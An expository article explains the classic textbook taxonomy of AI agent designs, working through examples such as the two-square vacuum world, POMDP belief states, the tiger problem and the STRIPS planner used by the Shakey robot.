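# Reflex, model-based, goal-based, utility-based and learning agents: the textbook designs and their use today

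## What are the textbook agent designs, and where do they come from?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A robot with cameras and motors is an agent, and so is a program that receives and sends network packets. The best-known classification of agent programs comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a university textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It has four basic designs: the simple reflex agent, the model-based reflex agent, the goal-based agent and the utility-based agent. A learning agent is any of these with added parts that change it based on experience. The first edition came out in 1995 and the fourth in 2020 (copyright 2021). The preface to the fourth edition points to a list of more than 1,400 schools that have used the book (Russell and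 Norvig, 2021).

*Intelligent Agents*, chapter 2 of the third edition (2010), defines the terms the scheme needs. A percept is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far. A performance measure is an external standard that scores the agent's behaviour by the states the environment goes through. A rational agent picks, for every percept sequence, the action with the highest expected score given that evidence and whatever knowledge the designer built in. Partial observability means that the current percept does not reveal everything relevant to the choice of action. The agent function maps every possible percept sequence to an action, and it describes behaviour purely from the outside. The agent program is the code that runs on the machine, and many different programs can implement the same function. The function takes the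 whole percept sequence as input, but the program takes only the current percept and returns an action, so a program whose choices depend on earlier percepts has to store them. *Agents and Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, likewise notes that an agent can use only the part of its history that it has encoded in memory.

### The vacuum world and the taxi

The chapter uses two examples throughout. One is the vacuum-cleaner world, which has two squares, A and B. At each step the agent perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

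Whether that makes a good agent depends on the performance measure. The obvious measure, the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift, is a bad one because an agent can maximise it by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig instead award one point for each clean square at each time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps. They assume that the agent starts out knowing the layout but not where the dirt is, that clean squares stay clean, and that sucking always works. Under those assumptions, they claim that the simple function is rational, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected score.

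The agent cannot see whether the other square is dirty. Moves carry no penalty here, so it may as well go and look. The missing information therefore doesn't affect its choice of action, and the definition of observability covers only information that does. If the agent were to lose a point for each move, the information would matter, and the same two squares would be only partially observable under that performance measure.

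The automated taxi is the hard case. Its performance measure combines safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit, some of which conflict. Its environment contains other traffic, pedestrians, stray animals and potholes, and no sensor reveals what other drivers are thinking. Early decisions affect later parts of the trip, and the traffic keeps moving while the program computes. Almost the only thing that makes the task easier is that the designer mostly knows in advance how the driving environment works in general.

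### Why not write everything down?

The most direct way to build an agent is to write out its function in full. The table-driven agent adds each new percept to a record of all the earlier ones, then looks up the whole sequence in a table that gives an action for each entry. If the designer has filled in the table correctly, the agent does exactly what it should, but the objection is that the table is too large.

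Let P be the set of possible percepts and T the number of percepts the agent will receive in its lifetime. The table needs an entry for every sequence of length 1, every sequence of length 2, and so on up to length T:

number of entries = Σ |P|^t, for t from 1 to T

In the two-square vacuum world, |P| is 4, so the table for ten steps has 4 + 16 + 64 + … + 1,048,576 = 1,398,100 entries. For the full lifetime of 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 10^602. Most of those sequences could never occur. The chapter's own excerpt from the table has a row in which square A is clean and then dirty, though under the stated assumptions clean squares stay clean. The formula counts such rows because it doesn't account for how the world works.

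According to Russell and Norvig, the table for chess would have at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. The table for the taxi would be far larger. A single camera delivers about 70 megabytes a second, or roughly 2 × 10^12 bits in an hour of driving. The number of possible hour-long videos is 2 raised to that power, so the table would have more than 10^600,000,000,000 entries.

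*Intelligent Agents*, the first edition's version of the chapter (Russell and Norvig, 1995), includes an exercise that shows how much the size of an agent's table depends on the choice of percepts. A vacuum cleaner works on a two-by-two grid and can always finish in nine actions or fewer. Its three on-off sensors, for bumps, dirt and its home square, give eight possible percepts and a table of 153,391,688 entries. If the designer removes the need for the bump and home sensors, two percepts remain and the table shrinks to 1,022 entries.

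The chess table is also too large for any designer to have time to fill in, or for any agent to learn all the right entries from experience. The third edition adds that even when a table is small enough to build, the designer still has no guidance about what to write in it. The 1995 edition also objects that a table-driven agent has no autonomy. Every choice is built in, so if the environment changes unexpectedly, the agent is lost.

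Russell and Norvig set AI the task of producing the same behaviour with a small program. They compare the lookup table to the printed tables of square roots that engineers used until the 1970s, which a five-line program for Newton's method has replaced. In the vacuum world, the best action under the free-moves measure depends only on the current percept, so three short rules can replace the whole table: suck if the square is dirty, go right from A, go left from B. The table and the three rules are different agent programs that implement the same agent function.

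### Four designs and one basis for sorting them

The four designs are four ways of writing such a program.

- A simple reflex agent applies condition-action rules to the current percept alone. The taxi's standard rule is to brake if the car in front is braking.
- A model-based reflex agent also applies rules, but to an internal state that tracks the part of the world it cannot currently see. To keep that state up to date it needs a world model, meaning information about how the world changes by itself and in response to the agent's actions.
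- A goal-based agent stores a description of the situations it should bring about, such as being at the passenger's destination. It predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those that lead there.
- A utility-based agent scores predicted outcomes with a utility function and picks the action with the highest expected score. It can therefore trade speed against safety where a goal only separates arriving from not arriving.

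According to the summary of the 1995 chapter, the designs differ by "the kind of information made explicit and used in the decision process", and the third edition keeps the same wording. The kinds of information are rules, a model, goals and a utility function. Learning is not on the list because an agent can learn any of them.

This basis sorts programs, and programs in different classes can produce the same behaviour. The three-rule vacuum cleaner is rational by the performance measure above, yet it contains no utility function. A utility-based program could calculate the expected score of each action and then perform the same actions in the same two squares. An observer who saw only the actions could not tell which design produced them.

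It is less clear how explicit the information has to be. *Intelligent Agents* says that its talk of rules and matching is purely conceptual, and that a collection of logic gates could implement a reflex agent. It also allows a world model to take the form of simple Boolean circuits, so "explicit" cannot mean written in a form that a person could read. It comes closest to a test in its case for goal-based agents, where the advantage of explicit knowledge is that someone can modify it. A goal-based taxi drives somewhere else if its stored destination is changed, whereas a reflex taxi would need new rules for every junction. This criterion works well for a program somebody wrote by hand, but it is harder to apply to a program whose parts nobody labelled.

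### From 1987 to the fourth edition

Agent classifications of this kind are older than the textbook. The last chapter of *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Genesereth and Nilsson, 1987) covers the architecture of intelligent agents, starting with tropistic agents and moving on to hysteretic agents, knowledge-level agents and a few further variants. A tropistic agent reacts to its present surroundings, and is named after tropism, the biological term for a direct response to a stimulus. A hysteretic agent has an internal state, and is named after hysteresis, the dependence of a system on its past. A knowledge-level agent holds its information as logical sentences and reasons from them to an action. The first two correspond closely to the simple reflex agent and the reflex agent with state.

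It is uncertain whether Russell and Norvig took the idea from the 1987 book. They do not mention it in the historical notes to their 1995 chapter. In the third edition's notes, they write that AI had spent most of its history on isolated components such as theorem provers and vision systems, and they call the book's discussion of whole agents "an influential exception". They also credit it with a full logical analysis of goal-based agents.

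A more likely source for the sorting principle is Russell's own earlier work. Russell (1989), in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, divided the knowledge an agent can have into classes that run from fully declarative to fully compiled. Declarative knowledge consists of statements about the world that a program still has to reason with, while compiled knowledge leads almost directly to an action. Different combinations of these classes gave different "execution architectures", and compilation turned the slower kind into a faster kind with approximately the same behaviour. Two years later Russell and Eric Wefald returned to the theme in their book *Do the Right Thing*, which the 1995 notes cite for its treatment of a variety of agent architectures. Furcy (1999), in a summary of the book's second chapter, counts four execution architectures. The 1995 chapter explains reflex agents in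 very similar terms. They make no explicit use of information about the future because the designer has already worked out the correct action for various cases, so a condition-action rule can be read as the designer's reasoning in compiled form.

The designs came from several traditions, according to the notes to *Intelligent Agents*. Reflex agents were the main model for behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who tried to reduce an organism to its stimuli and responses, and the later functionalists added internal state. Goal-based agents go back to Aristotle's account of practical reasoning. The first robot built on a logical version of that idea was Shakey, which the notes date by a 1971 paper. Utility-based agents spread through AI in the 1990s, and *Intelligent Agents* says Judea Pearl's 1988 textbook on probabilistic reasoning was probably the largest single cause. The scheme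 put these designs into one set of diagrams, though other textbooks divide the field differently.

The first version of the scheme, published in 1995, had four designs and no learning agent. Russell and Norvig did call for agents that learn, since they defined autonomy as the extent to which an agent's own experience determines its behaviour. They called the second design "agents that keep track of the world", and they described environments as "accessible" where later editions use "observable". The vacuum world appeared only in the exercises, as a larger grid than the later two-square version and with a different performance measure. The agent earned 100 points for each piece of dirt, lost one for each action, and lost 1,000 for switching off away from home.

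By the third edition, the chapter had a section on turning all four designs into learning agents, with a diagram that the notes trace to work from 1978. The section was probably added in the second edition (2003), since descriptions of that edition already list learning agents as a fifth class. Calling them a fifth class is misleading, because in the learning diagram, what the chapter had previously treated as the whole agent is a single component, and the other components exist to improve it.

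The fourth edition updates the taxi example, giving it lidar, a touchscreen and typically eight cameras, and drops the earlier editions' warning that such a vehicle was somewhat beyond existing technology. The larger change is that Russell and Norvig no longer assume that the objective is fixed or that the system fully knows it. They explain in the preface that they used to define the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. Chapter 2 now allows for an unknown performance measure. For example, a taxi driver usually cannot tell whether a new passenger wants a leisurely trip or a fast one, and an agent in that position may have to find out by interacting with the passenger. This fits a little awkwardly with the utility-based design of the third edition, which described the utility function as essentially an internal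 version of the performance measure, because a designer who is unsure of the measure cannot give the agent a definite version of it.

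## What can an agent do with rules alone, and what does memory add?

A simple reflex agent turns each percept into a short description of the situation, finds the first rule whose condition matches that description, and returns that rule's action. In the pseudocode of *Intelligent Agents*, INTERPRET-INPUT produces the description and RULE-MATCH finds the rule. The agent keeps nothing from one percept to the next except its rules.

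In the two-square vacuum world, the agent has little to interpret because each percept already consists of a location and a dirt reading. Suppose the agent starts in square A and both squares are dirty. It perceives [A, Dirty], the rule about dirt matches, and it sucks up the dirt. It then perceives [A, Clean], so the rule for A matches and it moves right. In B it sucks again, perceives [B, Clean] and moves left, then shuttles between the two clean squares for as long as it runs. The order of the rules matters because [A, Dirty] also satisfies "if in A, go right", and a program that tried that rule first would leave the dirt where it was. In *The Vacuum World*, a Python notebook that goes with the textbook, the whole program is one conditional expression.

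A simple reflex agent works only if the current percept is enough for the right decision. The taxi's rule is to brake when the car in front brakes, and a single video frame is enough to show this if that car has a centrally mounted brake light. Older cars arrange their tail lights, brake lights and turn signals differently, so one frame doesn't always show whether they are braking. Russell and Norvig point out that a simple reflex agent behind such a car would either brake continuously for no reason or never brake at all.

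### The vacuum cleaner without its location sensor

Losing one sensor causes the same kind of trouble in the vacuum world. An agent with only a dirt sensor has two possible percepts, Dirty and Clean. It should suck when it perceives Dirty, but it also needs one fixed action for Clean, and neither direction works from both squares. If the rule is "go left", an agent that starts in A, the left square, cleans it and then tries to go left forever, because it stays in place and keeps perceiving Clean. "Go right" fails in the same way from B. According to *Intelligent Agents*, simple reflex agents often cannot avoid infinite loops in partially observable environments.

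A coin flip breaks the loop. Let the agent choose left or right with equal probability whenever it perceives Clean, so that each flip has a one-half chance of taking it to the other square. Let E be the expected number of steps until it gets there. The agent always spends one step, and half the time it is then back where it began:

E = 1 + ½E, so E = 2

The chance that the coin-flipping agent is still stuck after ten flips is about one in a thousand. The earlier measure gives one point per clean square per step. Over 1,000 steps, with both squares dirty at the start, an agent that can sense its location scores 1,998, because one square is clean after each of the first two steps and both are clean after every later step. The coin-flipping agent averages 1,997. The agent with the fixed rule "go left" also scores 1,998 if it starts in B, but only 1,000 if it starts in A.

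Russell and Norvig consider randomness a useful trick for simple reflex agents, but say that a more sophisticated deterministic agent can usually do much better in single-agent environments. Here, an agent with one bit of memory does better than one that flips a coin. It can remember whether it has already tried going left and, if so, try going right. It reaches the other square in one move from B and two from A, an average of 1.5 if both starting squares are equally likely.

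### What theory proves about acting without memory

Theorists study such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent can see which state the world is in. Each action brings a numerical reward and moves the world to a next state. The reward and the fixed probability of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. In a POMDP, the agent sees an observation instead of the state, and several states can produce the same observation. A simple reflex agent has a memoryless policy, meaning that it picks its action, or a probability for each action, from the current observation alone.

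An agent that can see the state doesn't need memory to act optimally. Every MDP with finitely many states and no deadline has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argue in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that algorithms can find such a policy efficiently in theory, but they thought more research was needed to solve large problems quickly.

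Almost none of this holds once different states look alike. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this with a world of two states, 1a and 1b, that produce the same observation. The agent has two actions, A and B. In 1a, B moves it to 1b for a reward of R, while A leaves it in 1a for a reward of −R. In 1b the actions swap roles, so the right action is always the one that moves the agent to the other state.

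Discounting makes it possible to add up rewards over an endless run. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. An agent without memory that always picks the same action earns R at most once, because that reward takes it to the state where its action is wrong, and it stays there, losing R at every step. An agent that chooses between A and B by flipping a fair coin averages zero. An agent that alternates between A and B loses R at most once and then earns R at every step, because each successful move puts it in the state where the other action is right.

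| Policy | Total discounted reward | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and picks the right action | R/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Alternates A and B (worst case) | −R + γR/(1−γ) | 8 |
| Flips a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the same action (best case) | R − γR/(1−γ) | −8 |

Every non-zero figure in the table is proportional to R, so raising R widens the gaps without limit. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that confusing just two states can lower an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. They also prove that the best memoryless random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best memoryless deterministic one, yet arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state. They conclude that there is no basis for hoping that standard learning methods get only gradually worse as more of the state is hidden.

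A short essay, *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*, goes through the same example and adds that the agent must not see its rewards as they arrive, because they would reveal the hidden state. One commenter writes, "Randomness is one way to counter state when you don't have state." The alternating policy uses no randomness, but the agent has to remember its last action. Singh and colleagues exclude such policies from their framework and admit that they do so only to save computation.

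Hidden states also make it harder to say which memoryless policy is best. In an MDP, one policy can maximise the value of every state at once. Singh and colleagues construct a POMDP with four states and three observations in which the agent has a real choice at only one observation. Making one action more likely there raises the value of a second observation and lowers the value of the third. Changing the policy changes both how often the agent is in each of the states that look alike and what it earns in them. Singh and colleagues recommend ranking policies by average reward per step, which gives a single number to maximise.

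The same interdependence helps explain why the best memoryless policy is hard to find. With 30 observations and four actions, there are 4^30 deterministic memoryless policies, or about 10^18, and a designer can't safely choose the action for each observation separately. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even the best memoryless policy may perform very poorly, as Kaelbling (1996) notes in a survey of reinforcement learning. In her example, an agent is trying to get to a printer, and every deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average, much as the vacuum cleaner without a location sensor never reaches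 the other square if it starts on the wrong side.

These are worst cases, and many practical problems are milder. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable environments. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* reports that the learning algorithm Sarsa(λ) can efficiently find the best deterministic memoryless policy in several test problems from the literature. One standard test, a grid world from Littman's 1994 work, has 46 states but only 30 different observations. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh (1998) defend the approach because methods that use memory to reconstruct the hidden state are notorious for requiring a lot of computation. So a designer can reasonably start without memory if most look-alike states call for the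 same action or if a wrong action does little harm, though neither is true of the two-state example.

### Adding an internal state

The model-based reflex agent has one extra step. Besides its internal state, world model and rules, it keeps a record of its last action. When a percept arrives, the program first runs

state ← UPDATE-STATE(state, action, percept, model)

and then matches a rule against the new state, exactly as before. The last action is among the inputs because the agent has to work out what that action did, including its effects on parts of the world that the sensors don't reach.

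The taxi's model might include that an overtaking car will generally be closer behind than it was a moment ago, that turning the steering wheel clockwise turns the car to the right, and that driving north on a freeway for five minutes puts the taxi about five miles further north. The updated state is often only a best guess. If a large truck has stopped in front of the taxi, the program may have to decide what to do without knowing why.

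The 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents* presents the same idea more generally. Its skeleton agent updates its memory twice per cycle, once with the new percept and once with the action it has just chosen. Neither version explains how to write the update, because that depends on the environment. In *The Vacuum World*, the general update function is left empty, with a note to the programmer to fill it in.

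The update is easy to write for the two-square vacuum world, where memory improves the agent's score once each move subtracts one point. As before, both squares start dirty, the agent starts in A, and the run lasts 1,000 steps. The model contains three facts: clean squares stay clean, sucking cleans the current square, and moving changes the agent's location. The agent sucks if the current square is dirty, does nothing if both squares are clean, and otherwise moves to the other square.

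| Step | Percept | Internal state after the update | Action | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, Dirty | A dirty, B unknown | Suck | 1 |
| 2 | A, Clean | A clean, B unknown | Right | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | B, Dirty | A clean, B dirty | Suck | 2 |
| 4 to 1,000 | B, Clean | A clean, B clean | Nothing | 2 each |

The total is 1 + 0 + 2 + 997 × 2 = 1,997. At step 3 the percept contains nothing about square A. The agent has "A clean" from its earlier state, and it can keep that entry because in its model clean squares stay clean.

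The simple reflex agent does the same for three steps and earns the same three points. It then keeps moving between clean squares and earns 2 − 1 = 1 point per step, bringing its total to 1,000. The textbook sets this case as an exercise. In *Homework #2*, a student's solution for a university course, Lanigan concludes that a simple reflex agent can't be perfectly rational here, while an agent that keeps track of the squares can. Lanigan adds that either design could be rational if the sensors showed the condition of both squares at once, because the percept would contain everything the memory supplies.

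The score of 1,000 depends on the particular rules, and a designer can do better without adding memory. Suppose the agent goes right from a clean A but does nothing in a clean B. If it starts in A it scores 1,997, the same as the agent with memory. If it starts in B it never visits A, and it scores 1,000. Randomness works from either square. Let the agent leave a clean square with probability p at each step. A small p saves on pointless moves later, but it delays the first trip to the other square. The expected score is very nearly

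1,999 − 1/p − 998p

which is highest when p is about 1/32. The agent then scores about 1,936 on average. A well-chosen random rule therefore recovers most of what memory adds in this world, though a designer has to know the length of the run to choose p.

The agent with memory depends just as much on its assumptions. Another of the textbook's exercises gives every clean square a 10% chance of becoming dirty at each step. A square that the agent left clean n steps ago is then still clean with probability 0.9^n. After seven steps this is 48%, so the entry "A clean" in its memory is more likely false than true. In the same set of exercises, the dirt sensor is wrong 10% of the time. In such a world the agent can record in its internal state how likely each possibility is.

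### Belief states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the problem through the example of a robot in an office building. The robot's moves sometimes fail, and its sensors sometimes confuse one kind of junction with another. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess can't express that uncertainty, so the paper uses a belief state, a probability distribution over all the states the world might be in.

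Let b(s) be the probability that the agent currently assigns to state s. It takes action a and receives observation o. The new probability of a state s′ follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summing over all s

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after the action has led to s′. The sum is the predicted probability of ending up in s′, before the agent observes o. Multiplying by O corrects this prediction using the observation, and dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is the UPDATE-STATE function for an internal state made of probabilities, with T and O as the model.

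Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. Square 3 is the goal, and the agent recognises it on arrival, but the other three squares look the same. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. A move blocked by the end of the corridor leaves the agent in place. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to being in each of squares 1, 2 and 4, then moves east.

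The predicted probabilities are 0.067 for square 1, 0.300 for square 2, 0.333 for square 3 and 0.300 for square 4. The agent doesn't see the goal, so it is not in square 3. The other three probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing each by that total gives a belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is in square 4, at the eastern end, although it has made the same observation twice and that observation alone can't distinguish square 4 from squares 1 and 2.

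A belief state is enough for optimal choice because of the Markov property. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action, so the past matters only as evidence about the current state, and the belief state includes all that evidence. Two agents with different histories but the same belief state face the same probabilities of every future observation and reward under any plan, so the same plan is best for both. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. An agent can discard its percept sequence, which grows at every step, and keep one probability per state.

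The POMDP then becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are belief states, and the expected reward of an action is its average reward over the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this is the true expected reward, because a state estimator built from a correct model produces the true probabilities. The agent is therefore not rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state, though it may seem to be. If T or O is wrong, however, the agent can be confidently mistaken.

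### The tiger problem

In the best-known small example in Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

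The agent begins with a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left. If it hears the tiger on the left, the update is simple, because listening doesn't move the tiger:

b′ = 0.85 × 0.50 / (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85

A second sound from the left gives

b′ = 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.50.

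Opening the right-hand door is worth 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100 points on average, where b is the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. This is −45 before any sounds, −6.5 after one sound from the left, and about +6.7 after two. On the last step of a run, listening loses 1 point and can't inform a later decision, so opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if b exceeds 0.90.

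This also shows why an agent needs to remember more than the most probable state. After one sound the tiger is most probably on the left, but an agent that treated this as certain would open the right-hand door and lose 6.5 points on average. The right choice depends on how certain the agent is. Listening doesn't change what is behind the doors, so it is worth its penalty only because it changes the agent's belief. The POMDP framework evaluates every action by its reward, its effect on the world and the information it supplies, so it needs no separate category for information-gathering actions.

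The best policy also depends on how much time remains. With two steps left, the agent should always listen first so that it can make a better-informed decision on the last step. If it opened a door immediately, the tiger would move, leaving the agent with a belief of 0.50 and one step to go, when it could do no better than listen.

In Kaelbling and colleagues' solution for an endless run with discounted rewards, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. It listens 2.7 times per door on average, avoids the tiger 97% of the time, and gains about 4 points per door, or 1.1 points per step. An agent without memory can't count sounds. If it opens a door based only on the latest sound, it loses at least 6.5 points on average, so its best policy is to listen forever and lose 1 point per step.

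An agent can follow the rule without a belief state by keeping a counter that runs from −2 to +2 and changing it by one with each sound. Kaelbling and colleagues call the general version a plan graph. Each node names an action, and the observation that follows determines which node comes next, so the agent only has to remember its current node. They derived the graph from the full model, including its probabilities, but a program that runs the graph doesn't contain those probabilities.

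How much memory an agent needs depends on how reliable its evidence is. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to hear five more sounds on one side than on the other before it opens a door. A lead of four would already put its belief at 0.92, but the 0.90 threshold for opening a door applies only at the last step, and with many steps left it is still worth listening again. Kaelbling and colleagues note that there is no known limit on how large the best plan graph can be for a problem of a given size. The graph can also be very hard to compute, since finding the best policy for a general POMDP is PSPACE-hard even over a fixed number of steps, which most computer scientists believe is worse than NP-hard.

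### Memory without a model

The tiger counter fits the textbook scheme awkwardly because it has an internal state but no world model. The taxi's solution to the brake-light problem, which Russell and Norvig give as an example of internal state, is similar. The program stores the previous camera frame and compares it with the current one to detect when two red lights at the edges of the vehicle ahead go on or off together. It doesn't predict how traffic moves or what its own steering does. The agent that alternates between A and B likewise needs no world model, only one stored bit.

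The name "model-based reflex agent" implies both memory and a model of the world, but an agent can have memory without a model. The exercises in *Intelligent Agents* use the broader phrase "reflex agent with state", which covers agents with memory whether or not they have a model. Ivanov, in work on learning in POMDPs, defines memory as a finite-state machine that changes its state according to the last action and observation. A designer can specify such a machine, or use a learning algorithm to search for a good one, without knowing any of the world's probabilities. *Learning Policies with External Memory* also distinguishes memory from models, sorting approaches to partial observability into memoryless, finite-memory and model-based ones.

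A model helps an agent keep its memory accurate when hidden parts of the world change while it isn't looking. From a stored camera frame showing where an overtaking car was, the agent can use a model to estimate where the car is now. Singh and colleagues object that methods for estimating the state usually rest on strong assumptions, such as knowing in advance how many states there are. The estimation is also demanding, and anything else the agent learns before the estimates become accurate is wasted effort. A fixed-size memory avoids that effort, but the designer has to guess how much of the past will matter.

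### Three meanings of "model-based"

A "model-based" agent, in the textbook's sense, uses a model to keep track of the present. The vacuum cleaner that remembers square A is model-based, though it never considers what different actions would do. It updates its state, and then a rule gives the action.

Planning uses a model to predict the results of actions the agent has not yet taken. This can be the same model the agent uses to track the current state. The belief update applies T(s, a, s′) to the action the agent has just performed, but a program could also apply it to each available action and compare the outcomes. *Intelligent Agents* states that goal-based agents use the same model as model-based reflex agents to make these predictions. Tracking and planning can also occur separately. For example, a route planner with a complete and current map has nothing hidden to track, but it still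 needs predictions to choose a route.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, "model-based" and "model-free" describe how the program arrives at its policy. A model-based method learns or is given the probabilities of the world's transitions and calculates a policy from them. A model-free method adjusts its policy, or its estimates of future reward, directly from experience. For example, Singh and colleagues note that TD(0), an algorithm that estimates how much reward a policy will bring, doesn't require the transition probabilities.

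An agent can therefore be model-based in one sense and not in another. The tiger counter was calculated from a full model, but the finished program neither uses a model to track the tiger nor predicts anything. Conversely, a model-free learning method can train a program that has memory, and experiments are needed to determine whether such a program develops a world model.

The internal state of a reflex agent can also include something that isn't a fact about the world, such as a destination. Russell and Norvig give the example of a taxi with a rule to fill up with petrol on the way home unless the tank is at least half full. The destination exists only in the agent's memory, since the same taxi could be in exactly the same place at the same time with a different destination. In this design, the destination is one more condition for the rules to match, and the program doesn't predict which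 turn would bring the taxi closer to home.

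## What changes when an agent has explicit goals or a utility function?

A taxi with a stored destination and a rule for every junction can drive home, but it follows a route that its designer worked out in advance. A goal-based agent works out the route itself, by applying its world model to actions that it has not yet taken. *Intelligent Agents* shows this design in a diagram without pseudocode. A simple version of the program has four steps:

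1. Update the internal state from the last action and the new percept, as before.
2. Use the model to predict where each available action would lead, then where each further action would lead from there, and so on.
3. Compare every predicted situation with the stored goal, and stop when one of them satisfies it.
4. Perform the first action of the sequence that leads to that situation.

When the next percept arrives, the program can run all four steps again. If everything has gone as predicted, it can instead save computation by continuing with the sequence it already has.

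### A taxi on a small map

Suppose a taxi's world model is a list of the six two-way roads in a town: Station–Bridge, Station–Market, Bridge–Market, Bridge–Park, Market–Hospital and Park–Airport. The taxi is at the station and its goal is to be at the airport. It uses breadth-first search, which looks at every place one road away, then every place two roads away, and so on.

| Roads driven | New places the taxi could reach | Is one of them the airport? |
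|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge, Market | No |
| 2 | Park (from Bridge), Hospital (from Market) | No |
| 3 | Airport (from Park) | Yes |

Tracing the last line back to the start gives the plan Bridge, Park, Airport, so the taxi drives to the bridge.

Now the passenger asks for the hospital instead. Somebody replaces "Airport" with "Hospital" in the stored goal and leaves the map and the search procedure alone. The same search finds the hospital after two roads, and the taxi drives to the market. A reflex taxi needs a new set of rules:

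| Taxi is at | Rule for the airport | Rule for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Go to Bridge | Go to Market |
| Bridge | Go to Park | Go to Market |
| Market | Go to Bridge | Go to Hospital |
| Park | Go to Airport | Go to Bridge |
| Hospital | Go to Market | Stop |
| Airport | Stop | Go to Park |

All six rules are different. The designer could write the rules for every destination in advance and add the destination to each rule's conditions, but a town with n places would then need n(n − 1) driving rules. That is 30 rules here and about 100 million in a city with 10,000 junctions.

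The goal-based taxi also adapts more easily when the world changes. If the road from the station to the bridge closes, it deletes that road from its model, and its next search finds the route through the market. The reflex taxi needs new rules at the station for trips to the bridge, the park and the airport. *Intelligent Agents* uses rain as its example. When it rains, a goal-based taxi updates its information about how well its brakes work, and all the behaviour that depends on braking changes too, whereas a designer would have to rewrite many of a reflex taxi's rules.

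A goal-based agent can derive some of those rules itself. For example, it could infer that it has to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead come on, because that car is slowing down and the goal is not to hit other cars. But it takes longer than a reflex agent to choose an action. The reflex taxi looks up one rule at the station, while the goal-based taxi examines all five other places before it moves. The extra time hardly matters in a town of six places, but it mattered a great deal to the first researchers who built a robot this way.

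### Shakey and STRIPS

Shakey was a wheeled robot about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on it from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*). The robot moved between rooms and pushed large boxes around. Its planner was a program called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver).

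*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) defines a problem by an initial world model, a set of operators and a goal. The world model is a set of logical formulas, such as AT(BOX2, c) for "box 2 is at location c" and ATR(a) for "the robot is at a". The goal is also a formula. Each operator describes an action by its precondition, a delete list of formulas to remove from the world model and an add list of formulas to put in. For example, to push an object from m to n, the robot and the object must both be at m. The delete list contains the formulas that place them at m, and the add list contains those that place them at n.

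STRIPS assumes that everything an operator doesn't list stays the same. This avoids the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything an action leaves unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) compare STRIPS with a system by their colleague Cordell Green that planned entirely by proving theorems. Green's system needed an explicit axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves. If the position of a box mattered to the solution, the system might have to prove after every move that the box was still there.

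Fikes and Nilsson rejected the kind of search the taxi used above because so many operators might apply in each situation that the tree of possibilities would be too large. They borrowed a strategy called means-ends analysis from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds. If the proof fails, the unfinished part shows what is missing. STRIPS then looks for an operator that would add the missing facts and makes that operator's precondition its next subgoal.

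In one of the paper's examples, the robot is at a, three boxes are at b, c and d, and the goal is for all the boxes to be in the same place. STRIPS fails to prove that the goal is already met, and one operator that would help is pushing box 2 from c to b. Its precondition is that the robot is at c, which the robot can reach directly from a. STRIPS applies the two operators to its model, finds that box 3 is still out of place, and repeats the process. The finished plan is to go from a to c, push box 2 to b, go from b to d, and push box 3 to b.

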